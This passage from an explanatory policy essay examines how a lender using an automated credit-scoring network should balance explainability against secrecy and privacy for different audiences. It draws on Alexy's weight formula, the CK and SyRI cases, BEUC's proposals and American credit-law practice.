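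The lender doesn't have to weigh explainability against the privacy of the baker's file, because it can describe an invented applicant instead. If the lender also checks payslips for forgery, it can keep the signs it looks for secret. But if it refuses someone because of that check, it should tell them that it doubts their payslip, so that they can ask their employer to confirm it.

| Audience | What the lender provides | What it withholds | Why |
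|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Notice that it uses an automated score, the kinds of data involved, test results, refusal rates by district, a contact for complaints | Weights, signs of forgery, anyone's file, rates for very small groups | The lender can't take back what it has published |
| Applicant | Her recorded figures and their source, the main reasons, the income or debts that would have been enough, the team that can reverse the decision | Weights, other people's files | She can correct and contest the decision without them |
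| Auditor | Access to the network for testing, decisions and repayments by group, files without names | Names, copies to take away | Finding patterns doesn't require knowing who people are |
| Regulator | Everything it needs, including the weights and named files | Nothing relevant to its inquiry | Its staff have a duty of secrecy, and it must be able to check the lender's claims |
| Court | The disputed material, without redactions | Material with no bearing on the case | The judge decides what the applicant and her lawyer may see |

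The arrangement in the table works only if the regulators and auditors in its lower rows use their access to examine the model. A regulator that has the right to see the weights but no staff who can test a neural network offers the applicant little protection, and an auditor paid by the lender may hesitate to report problems. Their scrutiny matters more when the lender discloses less to the public and the applicant.

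A proportionality test also helps only when the lender has an explanation it could disclose. If its explanation methods give conflicting reasons for the same refusal and it can't tell which is faithful, it has no such explanation. Under the expert group's rule, the lender should then stop using the network for refusals and go back to the card.

### Whether balancing favours the stronger party

Critics object that balancing explainability against other principles seems neutral but in practice lets the stronger party choose the outcome. When a lender refuses a loan, for example, it knows what is in its model and decides first what to disclose. That decision stands unless the applicant, who doesn't know what was withheld, complains. The lender can also spread the cost of a good legal argument over thousands of refusals, while the applicant would have to pay for one to contest a single refusal.

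The result of Alexy's formula depends heavily on who assigns the numbers. An independent judge might rate the harm of withholding the main reasons as serious and certain, and the harm of disclosing them as light and only plausible. That gives (4 × 1) / (1 × ½) = 8, which clearly favors disclosure. The lender might rate the applicant's loss as moderate and only plausible, and its own as serious and certain. That gives (2 × ½) / (4 × 1) = ¼, a result against disclosure. Both have followed the method correctly, but the arithmetic makes the lender's answer look more objective than it is.

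CK's case supports the critics. She won a final court decision in October 2019, but the ruling from Luxembourg came in February 2025, and the case still had to go back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, Europe's largest consumer organisation, describes an imbalance of information and power between companies and consumers. It warns that without clear guidelines the right in Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation".

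Abolishing the weighing would not solve this. If the right to an explanation were absolute, the applicant could read the baker's file, and she would get nothing if secrecy were absolute instead. The usual reply is that the problem is letting an interested party do the weighing, and that the law can give the job to someone else. The Court of Justice did so when it sent disputed secrets to authorities and courts. In the SyRI case, the judges counted the government's secrecy against it. Both decisions went against the party that held the secret, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that balancing always favours the strong. But they help only people whose disputes reach an authority or a court.

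American credit law suggests a better answer for everyone else. If the law sets a minimum explanation that every lender must give, applicants get the main reasons for a decision without a lawyer, and explainability is weighed against other principles only when they ask for more. The European ruling allows for this, since it forbids states to settle the balance in advance by denying access, and companies must provide some information whatever secrets they hold. But lenders will learn to meet a fixed minimum with stock phrases, as the American regulator found with its sample forms, so someone still has to compare the letters applicants receive with the actual decisions.

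BEUC proposes that companies explain significant decisions without being asked. A company that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed time, and the consumer could then complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. The deadline would matter a great deal because a lender, for example, loses almost nothing by delaying, while the applicant goes without a loan. Lawmakers could go further and require a lender that claims a trade secret to have a person reconsider the application from the beginning while the authority examines the claim. The lender would then have to pay for a new review each time it claimed a secret, and would probably make fewer such claims.
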